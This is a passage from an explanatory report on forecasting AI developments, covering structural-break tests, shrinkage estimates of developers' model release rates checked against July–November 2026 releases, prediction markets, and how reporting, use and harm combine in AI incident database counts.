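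Adams and MacKay tried the method on British mining explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962. Like AI incidents, these are rare events whose underlying rate can change. The researchers assumed that the weekly rate changed about once every 1,000 weeks, and marked the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887 on their plot for comparison. When they applied the method to measurements taken while drilling a well, the forecast became less certain immediately after each change, as it should when most of the old data no longer apply.

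An AI developer keeps much of its staff, code and computing power through any change, so its old level gives some information about the new one. The basic method ignores that information. It also assumes that results within a run vary around a constant level, so when scores are rising, a forecaster should either subtract the growth trend before applying the method or give each run its own slope.

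### The danger of looking for a break

Often, somebody notices that the line on a chart seems to bend and tests whether the bend is statistically significant. The usual test compares one line through all the data with two lines that meet or jump at the chosen date. It produces an F statistic, which is larger the more the two lines improve the fit. The standard threshold for F assumes that the date was chosen without looking at the data.

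*Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) measured how often a test finds a false break when the date is chosen by searching the data. Economists suspected that the trend in US national output had changed after the war, perhaps because of the 1970s oil shock. Christiano generated 1,000 artificial histories from a model with no break, tested 154 possible dates in each, and kept the date with the largest F-statistic. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time found a break in 98% of the histories. Part of the excess came from thresholds that were too low for this kind of data even at a date fixed in advance, but with better thresholds the false alarm rate was still 72%.

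In the real data, the largest F statistic was 6.14, for early 1950. Christiano calculated that a value that high would occur by chance 0.5% of the time at a date picked in advance, but more than 40% of the time once he allowed for having searched for the date with the largest F.

He added that the search can be hard to see. A researcher might test only one date, but choose it on the advice of someone who had looked at the whole series. Testing AI progress for a bend at a famous model's release raises much the same problem, since the model may be famous because its score was surprising.

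Searching for the date of a break also exaggerates the break's size. *Inference After Estimation of Breaks* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2020) shows that an estimate chosen because it was the largest is biased away from zero, and that ordinary error ranges around it are too narrow. The leading developer in a ranking tends to be overrated for the same reason. One remedy is to use part of the data to choose the date and the rest to estimate the size of the change.

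A correct finding that growth has changed doesn't show that it changed suddenly. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that if a series speeds up smoothly and indefinitely, a break test with enough data will report a break, even though nothing in particular happened on the reported date. Research on global warming also shows how much results can depend on recent data. One analysis could not detect an acceleration in temperatures up to 2023, while another, with data up to 2024, reported one with over 98% confidence. Vera-Valdés tested directly for curvature in 432 successively longer stretches of data, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the repeated tests. With a gently curving trend, the acceleration became detectable between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in three temperature records, but was not yet detectable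 in two others.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a recent AI example that does allow for the search for a break date. It tested how well 20 AI models choose and interpret machine-learning experiments, mainly by measuring how much less computing a model needs than a human expert to reach the same result. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for a break at any date and found one at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The probability of such a strong break appearing by chance was below 0.1%. The measure doubled every 14 months before that release and every 3 months afterwards. When they resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and chose the break date afresh each time, the new doubling time was between 1.7 and 5 months in 95% of cases.

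That is fairly strong evidence of a slope change in that measure. But Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the same models on the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, and found no significant break. By that second measure, progress had doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The faster trend therefore applies to forecasts of efficiency, not to forecasts of "research ability" in general.

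Statistical tests are unlikely to detect a lasting change, or structural break, near the end of a series, where a forecaster most needs them, as Hansen notes in the lecture slides *Structural Breaks* (2012). Hansen recommends leaving out the first and last 15% of possible break dates, because estimates based on a handful of points are misleading. With 20 quarterly results, this rules out any break with fewer than three results after it.

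If the forecaster finds a break, Hansen advises fitting the forecast to the data after it. He acknowledges that there is no good theory of forecasting after breaks, and cites work showing that keeping some of the earlier data can help. In *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*, Boot and Pick (2017) recommend ignoring small breaks, even real ones. Suppose a hypothetical developer's old level is known precisely, it has shifted by d points, and the noise is 4 points. A forecast from the old level is off by d, while a forecast from a single new score is typically off by 4, so ignoring the break is better if it is smaller than 4 points. With four scores after the break, their average is typically off by 2, so only breaks below 2 points are worth ignoring. Shrinking the new average towards the old level can do better than either forecast.

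### Testing on later results

Two trend lines always fit past data at least as well as one, because they can be identical, but they may not forecast better. Suppose a developer's scores still follow a well-known trend, with noise of 4 points, and a forecaster draws a new line through the last two scores. The new line's forecast of the next score will typically miss by 9.8 points, compared with 4 for the old trend, because errors in the two scores tilt the line and extending it magnifies the tilt.

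Forecasters can compare candidate curves most fairly on results that weren't used to fit them. A forecaster hides the later part of the record, fits each curve to the earlier part, forecasts the hidden results and measures the errors. Then the forecaster reveals the next result, refits the curves and forecasts again. If a bend in the trend was only noise, a curve that includes it will fit the data that suggested it better than the old trend does, but will forecast later results less accurately.

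Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this procedure to compare eight curves, including a single straight line, a line with one break and several that speed up continuously. Each curve starts with at least four or five data points. Epoch AI measured errors at several distances ahead, but chose six months as the main one beforehand to avoid the temptation to pick a distance that favoured a preferred curve. It also checked whether removing a single observation would change which curve ranked first. If it would, the ranking depends on one model's result and isn't reliable enough for a forecaster to use.

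Held-out testing can still mislead. If someone tries fifty curves and keeps the one with the smallest held-out error, that curve may fit the held-out data by chance. Successive tests also overlap, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent tests would. And if the change came in the latest year, there is almost no data after it to hold out. The forecaster can then write down the candidate forecasts and their probabilities now, as in the three-explanation example, and test them against next year's score.

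### Evidence from outside the scores

Other evidence about a surprise is often available before next year's score. A forecaster can include it in the same calculation by estimating how much more likely that evidence would be under one explanation than under another.

After the hypothetical developer's first score of 8 above trend, the weights were 40% for chance, 40% for a level shift and 20% for a slope change. Suppose the forecaster then learns that the developer had greatly expanded its computing power before training the model, and judges that such an expansion is three times as common before a lasting improvement as before a lucky score. Tripling the weights for the two lasting changes gives 0.4, 1.2 and 0.6, which rescale to 18%, 55% and 27%. This revision is large, but smaller than the one the second score produced.

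The way a developer expands can help to separate a level shift from a slope change. A single purchase of chips that the developer keeps using suggests a level shift, while contracts that will add chips faster every year suggest a slope change. Similarly, acquiring one team might improve the next model and all later ones by about the same amount, but a research group that keeps growing could raise the pace.

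Epoch AI linked an acceleration in several measures to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also noted that developers had begun to use more computing power to run models, and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), at about the same time, so the timing can't show which change was responsible. The cause matters to a forecaster because developers may be able to scale up one of these changes for years but exhaust the gains from another quickly.

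A forecaster can also look for evidence of luck. If a surprising score came from one benchmark, they can look at the same model's results on others or ask for repeat runs. A surprise that appears only on the original test was probably noise or a good match between that test and the model's training. For incident counts, they can check whether other databases show the same rise.

However, it is easy to find an explanation after a surprise. Christiano observed that post-war economic history had several "big events" that could have changed the trend, and AI has a major launch, hire or data-centre deal most months. The forecaster should check how often the same kind of event preceded ordinary years. Suppose a large compute purchase preceded 80% of lasting jumps but also 70% of ordinary years (both figures hypothetical). The purchase is then only about 1.14 times as likely before a lasting jump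 as before an ordinary year, so it should barely change the weights. News of more compute, more staff and a new method also tends to arrive together, because one large investment can pay for all three. Multiplying a separate ratio for each would count that investment three times.

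## How should a developer's release rate be revised after a fast or slow year?

A forecaster has to estimate the noise in a benchmark score from published error ranges or repeat tests. The noise in a release count is easier to estimate, because a standard model of random events gives it directly from the average count. Deciding what to count as a release is harder than estimating the noise.

### What counts as a release

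SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts major releases by five developers. For the four quarters to June 2026, it lists six from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, four from Google, two from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and none from Meta. SwiftAlerts included each publicly available flagship model or "major version bump" and left out point releases. That distinction is hard to draw, since the list includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are numbered like point releases. SwiftAlerts concedes that reasonable people would draw the line elsewhere.

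Trackers that list every variant give far higher figures. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* (2026) has 32 OpenAI releases in the 180 days to early November 2026, against 18 for Google, 16 for Anthropic, 9 for Meta and 7 for DeepSeek. The 32 are eight models with four entries each, because the site lists a standard and a "Pro" version of every model and a bulk-processing edition of both. endoflife.date (2026), a site that records when software products appear and retire, has 41 OpenAI models for the year to June 2026, including models for speech, images and video, so OpenAI's total for that year is either 5 or 41, depending on what is counted.

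Meta's zero is also doubtful. Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new research unit, in April 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. But SwiftAlerts wrote in June that Meta had shipped no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, and Segreto (2026) wrote the same in *The Release Clock* in July. Perhaps both thought Muse Spark too weak to count, but a rule that depends on how good a model is will undercount releases by developers who have fallen behind.

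A recount needs a rule that two people would apply in the same way. One option is to count each new version number in a developer's main general-purpose line once, however many sizes, previews, retrained editions and specialised versions appear under it. For the year from July 2025 to June 2026, that gives:

- Anthropic 6 (Claude 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5), from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026)
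- OpenAI 6 (GPT-5 and 5.1 to 5.5), from endoflife.date
- Google 3 (Gemini 3, 3.1 and 3.5), from the changelog that Google (2026) keeps for programmers
- DeepSeek 3 (V3.1, V3.2 and V4), from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026)
- Meta 1 (Muse Spark)

Each developer's figure is within one of the SwiftAlerts tally, but even differences that small affect the statistics considerably.

### From a count to a rate

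In the Poisson model, releases happen at random and independently of each other, at a steady rate of λ per year. The probability of exactly k releases in a year is then λᵏe^(−λ) / k!. The mean and variance of the yearly count are both λ, so a forecaster who knows the average can also calculate how much the count should vary by chance.

The SwiftAlerts counts average 3.4 releases per developer. If all five developers had a true rate of 3.4 a year, each would have a 13% chance of six or more releases in a year, and there would be an even chance that at least one of them had that many. A spread as wide as the observed 6, 5, 4, 2 and 0 would occur by chance about 15% of the time. So the tally is only weak evidence that the developers' true rates differ.

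To allow for real differences, the model needs a distribution of true rates across developers. The usual choice is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ), with mean a/b and variance a/b². It is convenient because it has the same form as the Poisson formula. If a developer makes x releases in t years, the likelihood of that record is proportional to λˣe^(−tλ). Multiplying the two gives

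λ^(a+x−1) e^(−(b+t)λ),

which is another gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + t in place of b. The estimate of the developer's rate is its mean, (a + x) / (b + t). In effect, the forecaster starts with b imaginary years of observation containing a releases, and adds the real ones.

With one year of data, the estimate can also be written as

m + w(x − m), where m = a/b and w = 1 / (b + 1).

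This is the shrinkage formula again, with w = T / (T + E), where the noise variance E equals m.

The prior comes from the five counts, just as Efron and Morris took theirs from the batting averages. The counts have a variance of 5.8. Poisson noise accounts for 3.4 of that, which leaves 2.4 for real differences between developers. The weight on a developer's own year, w, is therefore 2.4 / 5.8, or 0.41, and the group average gets the rest. The gamma prior's parameters are b = 3.4 / 2.4 = 1.42 and a = 4.82.

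As with scores, a forecast of next year's release count must allow for random variation in that year. If the estimated rate is M, the variance of the count is M + M / (b + 1), where the first term is the random variation and the second is the uncertainty about the rate. For Anthropic, the variance is 4.5 + 1.9 = 6.3, which gives a typical error of 2.5 releases.

| Developer | Releases in SwiftAlerts tally | Estimated yearly rate | Range for next year (at least 80% likely) |
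|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 4.5 | 2–8 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 4.1 | 1–7 |
| Google | 4 | 3.6 | 1–7 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 2.8 | 1–5 |
| Meta | 0 | 2.0 | 0–4 |

The ranges overlap so much that this model barely separates Anthropic from Google. It does give Meta a sensible forecast, whereas a forecast based only on Meta's own record would be zero releases a year forever, with no uncertainty.

The weight of 0.41 on a developer's own year more than halves if the tally includes one disputed model, Muse Spark. Meta then has 1 release instead of 0, the variance of the counts falls to 4.3 and their mean rises to 3.6. That leaves only 0.7 for real differences between developers, so w drops to 0.16, Anthropic's estimate becomes 4.0 and Meta's becomes 3.2. The recount (6, 6, 3, 3 and 1) gives a w of 0.19. The weight is this sensitive because five counts are too few to measure how much developers really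 differ. A forecaster should probably try several values of w between 0.2 and 0.5 and see whether the decision at hand changes.

### What happened from July to November 2026

The developers' records from 1 July to 19 November 2026 allow a test of the forecasts over 142 days, about 0.39 of a year. The table compares the releases in that period, counted by the version-number rule, with the forecasts scaled to 142 days.

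| Developer | Forecast from SwiftAlerts tally | Forecast from recount | Actual | New version numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3 | Claude 5.1, 5.5, 5.2 |
| OpenAI | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4 | GPT-5.6, 6, 6.1, 6.2 |
| Google | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4 | Gemini 3.6, 3.7, 3.8, 4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1 | V4.1 |
| Meta | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3 | Muse Spark 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 |
| Total | 6.6 | 7.4 | 15 | |

Anthropic's notes have no entry for Claude Fable 5.2, but Epoch AI had published tests of it by 17 November. Google's count ends with the Gemini 4 family, whose later members appear in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Meta's count stops in early November and leaves out Muse Wonder, an October model with no version number.

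The total was about twice the forecast. No single developer's count was very surprising. Under the SwiftAlerts forecast, Anthropic had a 26% chance of three or more, and even Meta had about 6%. But a total of 15 or more had only about a 1% chance under either forecast. Four developers exceeded their forecasts together, as would happen if the whole industry's rate had changed. The model ruled out such a change by assuming a constant average rate.

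Anthropic's release rate did not revert in absolute terms. Its three releases in 142 days are a pace of nearly eight a year, above the earlier six that were supposed to be partly luck. It did revert relative to its rivals, from six releases when the average developer made 3.8 to three when the average was three. Meta also moved to the average, from below. OpenAI stayed above it, Google rose from below it to above it, and DeepSeek fell further below.

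Shrinkage therefore divided the total among developers well, even though it got the total wrong. If a forecaster had known there would be 15 releases, dividing them in proportion to the recounted year would have given a total squared error of 13.0, and dividing them in proportion to the shrunken estimates would have given 5.5. Starting from the SwiftAlerts counts, the errors are 15.2 and 5.4. Giving every developer three releases gives 6.0, so even after shrinkage, the developers' own records improved the division very little. Five developers over five months is a tiny test, but the result agrees with the baseball one.

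### Why the forecast was too low

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* lists 21 releases by ten laboratories in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. Segreto points out that much of this kind of rise comes from new entrants, so it overstates how much any one developer sped up. But Segreto also found rapid change within companies, in a count of 67 flagship releases that treats each same-day family as one release. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same periods.

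If rates double every year, the forecaster should scale up the old counts before using them. The middle of the test period came about 0.7 years after the middle of the baseline year, so the factor is 2^0.7, or about 1.6. This raises the recount's forecast from 7.4 releases to about 12. The chance of 15 or more is then around one in four, so a miss of that size would not be unusual. The same doubling would raise the forecasts for the full year to June 2027 from 4.5 to about 9 for Anthropic and from 2.0 to about 4 for Meta.

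The pace of releases may not keep doubling. Segreto thinks part of the latest speed-up was a one-time switch, when developers stopped saving their work for an annual flagship and began to publish smaller updates. That would raise the release rate once, without further doubling. Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, found a flat trend of about 20 models a month from the major laboratories between November 2025 and mid-August 2026. In June, a forecaster could reasonably have assumed either a flat or a doubling pace, so a good forecast for the test period would have given both figures, roughly 7 releases if the pace held and 12 if it kept doubling.

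#### Releases are more regular than chance

Companies plan releases, so the gaps between releases vary less than they would in a Poisson process, where the standard deviation of the gaps equals their mean. OpenAI's nine gaps between new version numbers, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 in November 2026, averaged 52 days with a standard deviation of 24. Anthropic's seven gaps from Claude 4.1 to Claude 5.5 averaged 59 days with a standard deviation of 40.

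Over a long period, the variance of the release count is roughly the Poisson variance times (standard deviation / mean)², where both are measured on the gaps between releases. This squared ratio is about 0.2 for OpenAI and 0.5 for Anthropic, or a third on average. Redoing the SwiftAlerts calculation with a third of the noise attributes 4.7 of the total variance of 5.8 to real differences between developers, which raises w from 0.41 to 0.8. Anthropic's estimate becomes 5.5 and Meta's 0.7.

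So the Poisson model probably overstates the role of chance, and a fast year deserves more weight than the model gives it. In this test, the higher weight would have improved the forecast for Anthropic but made the one for Meta much worse. The forecast total would have been just as low, because shrinkage moves each developer's forecast closer to or further from the average without changing the average.

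#### Names

Between 21 July and 2 September 2026 Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, which count as three releases. In the same period DeepSeek retrained V4 and published a new V4-Flash on 31 July and a new V4-Pro on 13 August. The new V4-Flash had the same architecture and size as the April preview, but DeepSeek described its results as far above those of the larger V4-Pro preview. Neither update counts as a release, because the version number stayed at 4. Counting dated updates would give DeepSeek four or five releases in the test period and close most of the gap with Google.

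No rule fully avoids this problem, because developers choose their own version numbers and can suddenly change how they assign them. Before revising a forecast after a fast year, it's worth checking whether the developer has started numbering updates that it used to release silently.

#### Government holds

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access to it on 12 June and restored access on 1 July. While Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in a limited preview and waited for the government's approval to release it broadly, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. GPT-5.6 reached OpenAI's public API on 9 July.

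Without that hold, the broad release would have come in June, and OpenAI would have had seven releases in the baseline year and three afterwards, instead of six and four. Such delays also break the assumption that releases are independent. A model that misses June comes out in July, so a slow half-year caused by a hold should make the forecast for the next half-year higher than usual. One government decision can also delay several developers at once, making their forecast errors correlated, whereas the Poisson model assumes they are independent.

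#### Reorganisation at Meta

By SwiftAlerts' count, Meta released seven major models between early 2023 and April 2025, or about three a year. At that rate, the chance of a year with no major release is roughly 5%. Bad luck was therefore not a very good explanation of Meta's gap, and the press had reported a better one.

*Life After Llama* recounts that in June 2025, after releasing Llama 4, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, brought in its co-founder Alexandr Wang and went on a hiring spree. Wang rebuilt Meta's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. The new team took nine months to build Muse Spark, according to Capital Brief's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first model from Zuckerberg's superintelligence team*. Version 1.1 followed in July, 1.2 in August and 1.3 in September, a pace that Laurent (2026) describes as roughly monthly in *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal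 Reasoning Evaluation Guide*.

Shrinkage moved Meta's forecast in the right direction, from 0 to 2.0, but for the wrong reason. The formula assumes bad luck, whereas Meta had stopped to rebuild, and it came back with different staff, a different product line and a much faster schedule. The old rate of three a year would also have been a poor guide. When a developer stops to rebuild, the gap ends with the new team's first model. The forecaster should expect a new release rate after that and be quite unsure what it will be. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promising "More to come soon" in July, and the promise proved accurate.

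### Self-improvement, or money and staff?

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, argued in a June post that if AI could improve itself even in a very limited way, developers should ship models and products faster and faster (Mollick 2026). He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other laboratory, including those that had seemed to be catching up in 2025. If he is right, the trend in release rates should become steeper at those two companies, and the gap between them and the rest should widen.

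SwiftAlerts tallied releases to check this and found that Anthropic's annual rate had roughly tripled since 2023, while OpenAI's had more than doubled. The proposed mechanism is that engineers at each company use its current model to write the code that trains and tests the next one, so each release helps the next arrive sooner. The models themselves don't learn between versions. Anthropic describes using its models this way in *When AI builds itself*.

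SwiftAlerts notes that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often could also produce a steeper line. The two companies with the fastest schedules were also among those with the most money and sought-after staff, and a chart of release dates can't separate these causes.

Releases after June fit Mollick's pattern poorly. By version number, Anthropic went from four releases in the first half of 2026 to three in the next 142 days, which is about the same pace. OpenAI went from three to four. The big accelerations were at Google, from two to four, and at Meta, from one to three. Meta had just spent billions on people and equipment, so money and staff seem to explain its recovery better than a compounding lead in AI tools.

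This doesn't refute the mechanism, since Google and Meta engineers can use AI to write code too. The version rule also misses some of Anthropic's launches. Counted by launch day, with every size of model included, Anthropic had six launches in the first half of the year and six more in the shorter period up to mid-November. But if AI assistance is speeding up everyone, it belongs in the industry-wide growth rate and isn't a reason to exempt Anthropic and OpenAI from shrinkage towards the group. Release counts are a weak test of the idea anyway, because a developer that gets more efficient may improve each model without releasing more often.

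### Release-date markets

On prediction markets such as Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens by a deadline, so the price can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. The price could in principle reflect information missing from release histories, such as rumours, leaked model names and employees' knowledge.

Some prediction market traders seem to have inside information about releases. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Whether or not the traders were insiders, a forecaster watching the price that week could have learned something from their bets.

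Market prices can also move sharply on nothing, or on something slightly different from the contract's question. In late March 2026 the price of a contract on DeepSeek V4 appearing by 31 March rose 36 percentage points in 24 hours, but DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April. The market site PredictMarketCap presented the jump as prediction markets at their most useful, picking up news before the headlines. Traders may well have been right that a release was close, but the contract required it by 31 March.

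Trading in these contracts can be thin. The market data site Struct shows $30,000 and 101 traders for a contract on OpenAI releasing a frontier model on 16 December 2025. The contract's rules count an open beta as a release but not a closed one, so a limited preview like GPT-5.6's would not have qualified.

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) offers larger-scale evidence from another subject. It covers 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened and had Polymarket contracts. One day before the first report, prices stood at 50% or more for only 56% of these events, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates traders knew. In sets of contracts that asked the same question with different deadlines, only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned when the event would happen, rather than whether it would. The timing of AI releases may be easier to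 predict than that of military strikes, because companies schedule releases and people leak the schedules, but an unannounced model is still closer to the unscheduled events than to a central-bank meeting.

Fan and colleagues recommend reading all the deadlines for one question together, which also works for releases. In late March, PredictMarketCap gave "Claude 5" a 3.6% chance of appearing by the end of the month and 21.5% by the end of April, which implies about 18% for April itself. The gamma-Poisson estimate for Anthropic, 4.5 releases a year, gives about a 31% chance of at least one release in any given month. The two figures are compatible because the first is for a named model and the second is for any new version. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April and the first Claude 5 model on 9 June.

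## What does a rise or fall in reported AI incidents measure?

Developers announce their releases, so the count is fairly certain once a forecaster has fixed a counting rule. Incident counts are much less certain because many harmful events never become public. The total in an incident database can therefore rise or fall even when the amount of harm hasn't changed.

### The totals so far

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Booth (2026) had already reported in TIME that there were more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024.

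Chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise this large. If yearly totals varied like Poisson counts, as in the release model, two years with the same underlying rate would typically differ by about 24, but these two differ by 129. The real noise is larger because incidents come in clusters, and one election or scam network can produce a dozen entries. Even so, noise is a much smaller problem for the field's total than working out which lasting change produced the rise.

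There is no full-year total for 2026 yet, but the database numbers its entries in order, which shows how quickly editors add them.

| Period | New entries | Per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 | Atherton |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 | Atherton |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 | Atherton |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 | Atherton |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 | AI Incident Database |

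Of the first 122 entries in the May–July batch, 47 describe events before 2026, including 37 from 2025. If Stanford counts incidents by event date, as the database does, those 37 alone would raise the 2025 total from 362 to about 400. A forecaster should therefore compare counts taken equally long after each year ended, for instance in the following spring.

The OECD's monitor has also recorded more incidents. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives a monthly count of 435 at the start of 2026, against a recent average of just over 300. But the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure safety either, because it also falls when newspapers print more stories about AI stocks.

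### Three factors in one number

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate the things that a raw count mixes together. Written as an equation, their breakdown is

count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability,

where the harm rate is the number of incidents per unit of use. The same equation holds for growth factors, so if we know how much the count, exposure and reporting have grown, we can calculate the change in the harm rate.

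Suppose that use of AI doubled between 2024 and 2025 and that a harmful event became 10% more likely to enter the database. With an unchanged harm rate, the count would have grown by a factor of 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. It actually grew by a factor of 1.554, so under these assumptions the harm rate fell by about 29%, to 1.554 / 2.2 = 0.706 times its 2024 level. The number of harmful events would still have risen by 41%, because use doubled and 2 × 0.706 = 1.41.

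The result depends heavily on the two growth figures. The table gives the change in the harm rate implied by the same 55% rise under other hypothetical assumptions.

| Growth in use | Reporting down 20% | Reporting up 10% | Reporting up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +62% | +18% | −14% |
| 100% | −3% | −29% | −48% |
| 200% | −35% | −53% | −65% |

Anyone who says the 2025 figures show AI becoming more dangerous, or safer, is therefore assuming something about use and reporting, whether or not they state it.

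The breakdown also matters for forecasting next year's count, because growth in use usually lasts, while a burst of press interest may fade. In the hypothetical case, suppose that in 2026 use grows by 50%, the harm rate falls by 10%, and the 10% gain in reporting disappears. The count would then grow by a factor of 1.5 × 0.9 / 1.1 = 1.23, to about 444. Another 55% rise would bring it to 562.

### From harmful event to database entry

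The reporting probability is a product of several probabilities. Somebody has to notice the harm (detection), trace it to an AI system (attribution), write it down (recording) and make it public (disclosure). Then an editor or a program that searches the news has to pick it up (capture).

Small changes at each step add up to a large change in the count. If half of all events passed each of the five steps, 3.1% would pass all five. If 55% passed each step instead, 5.0% would pass all five, and the count would rise by 61% with no change in use or harm. These figures are hypothetical, but the actual rise in 2025 was smaller than 61%.

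**Detection.** *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Harm spread thinly over many users is harder to notice. For example, nobody may realise that a hiring tool has been marking down a group of applicants until a researcher compares thousands of decisions.

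A harm can be linked to AI long after it happens. A patient had a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023, but editors did not record it until mid-2026, as an alleged failure of an AI navigation system.

Companies know the most about their own failures but have a reason not to write them down. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that plaintiffs could obtain an honest internal account of a harm and use it in a product-liability suit. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, writes that after eight years companies and governments haven't shared their records as he had hoped. Many companies instead keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports.

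Public AI incident databases depend mainly on press reports. Our World in Data (2026) warns that incidents are probably undercounted where media coverage is thin. Mengesha and colleagues say that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread harm.

AI incident databases differ greatly in what they pick up. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. They removed duplicates, so the smaller databases may hold more of these incidents than the figures suggest, but the gap is still very wide.

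An event that passes all five steps may still produce one entry or several. Sidhu and colleagues list the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open problem. A single entry can also cover a huge number of people, because editors sometimes write one record for a company's statement about all its users.

Breakdowns by type of harm are less reliable than the total. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which uses language models to classify the database's entries, had two experts rate the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions, so the count in a category could jump next year without any new incidents.

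### What happens when a count meets mandatory data

Driverless cars are a rare case where a count based on press reports can be checked against official records. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year, with penalties for non-compliance. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with the AI Incident Database, using methods that health agencies developed for incomplete disease reports.

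The first step was to correct for late reporting with nowcasting, which uses past delays to estimate how many recent events are still missing. For example, if half of events normally reach the database within a month, ten entries for a month-old period suggest about twenty events. The average delay was 170 days for driverless-car incidents, while the median delay was one day for deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI) after 2021. These figures aren't directly comparable, since a few very late reports can raise an average a lot, but they suggest that a single correction for the whole database would be wrong for both groups.

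The researchers then adjusted for growth in use and press attention. They measured car use by miles driven. Nobody counts deepfake use, so they estimated it from the popularity of eight open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and they used Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of attention. After these adjustments, the deepfake series shifted upwards in March 2022, while the raw count surged only in 2023.

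This result depends on rough stand-ins. GitHub stars show how many programmers liked a tool, not how many fakes people made with it. The estimated effect of searches was large but not statistically significant. Incidents also cause searches to rise, so adjusting for searches can remove some of the real harm from the estimate along with the publicity.

The comparison for cars went badly for the database. Its monthly counts ranged from 0 to 4, while the official ones went up to 22, and the correlation between them was 0.123. Shifting one series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised this only to 0.199, which was still not significant. The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", separately for each series. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is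 therefore

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062,

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The mismatch between official reports and the database was worst after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, following an accident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Official reports of Cruise collisions fell almost to zero, while the database's count rose because the press was covering the story. A forecaster using only the database could have projected more Cruise incidents even though the company had stopped operating its cars.

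Part of the disagreement comes from the comparison itself. The database's car entries include events outside California and events involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which need a human supervisor. More than half of the months have no entries, so even an unbiased sample of the official collisions would have followed the official counts only loosely. Abraham and colleagues argue that the database is still useful because experts can learn more from reading its entries than a model can from counting them. From the reports alone, they identified Cruise's arrival and departure as turning points in California, though this wasn't a blind test because they had also analysed the official record.

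The official mileage helps to explain the flat trend in the database. The database has 39 entries for 23.4 million miles driven between December 2020 and November 2024, or 1.67 per million miles. The count hardly changed over the period, while the rate per mile fell, though not by a statistically significant amount.

### Setting harm against use elsewhere

Few AI products have a measure of use comparable to a car's mileage, so researchers have to estimate it themselves. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations in which US users told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them.

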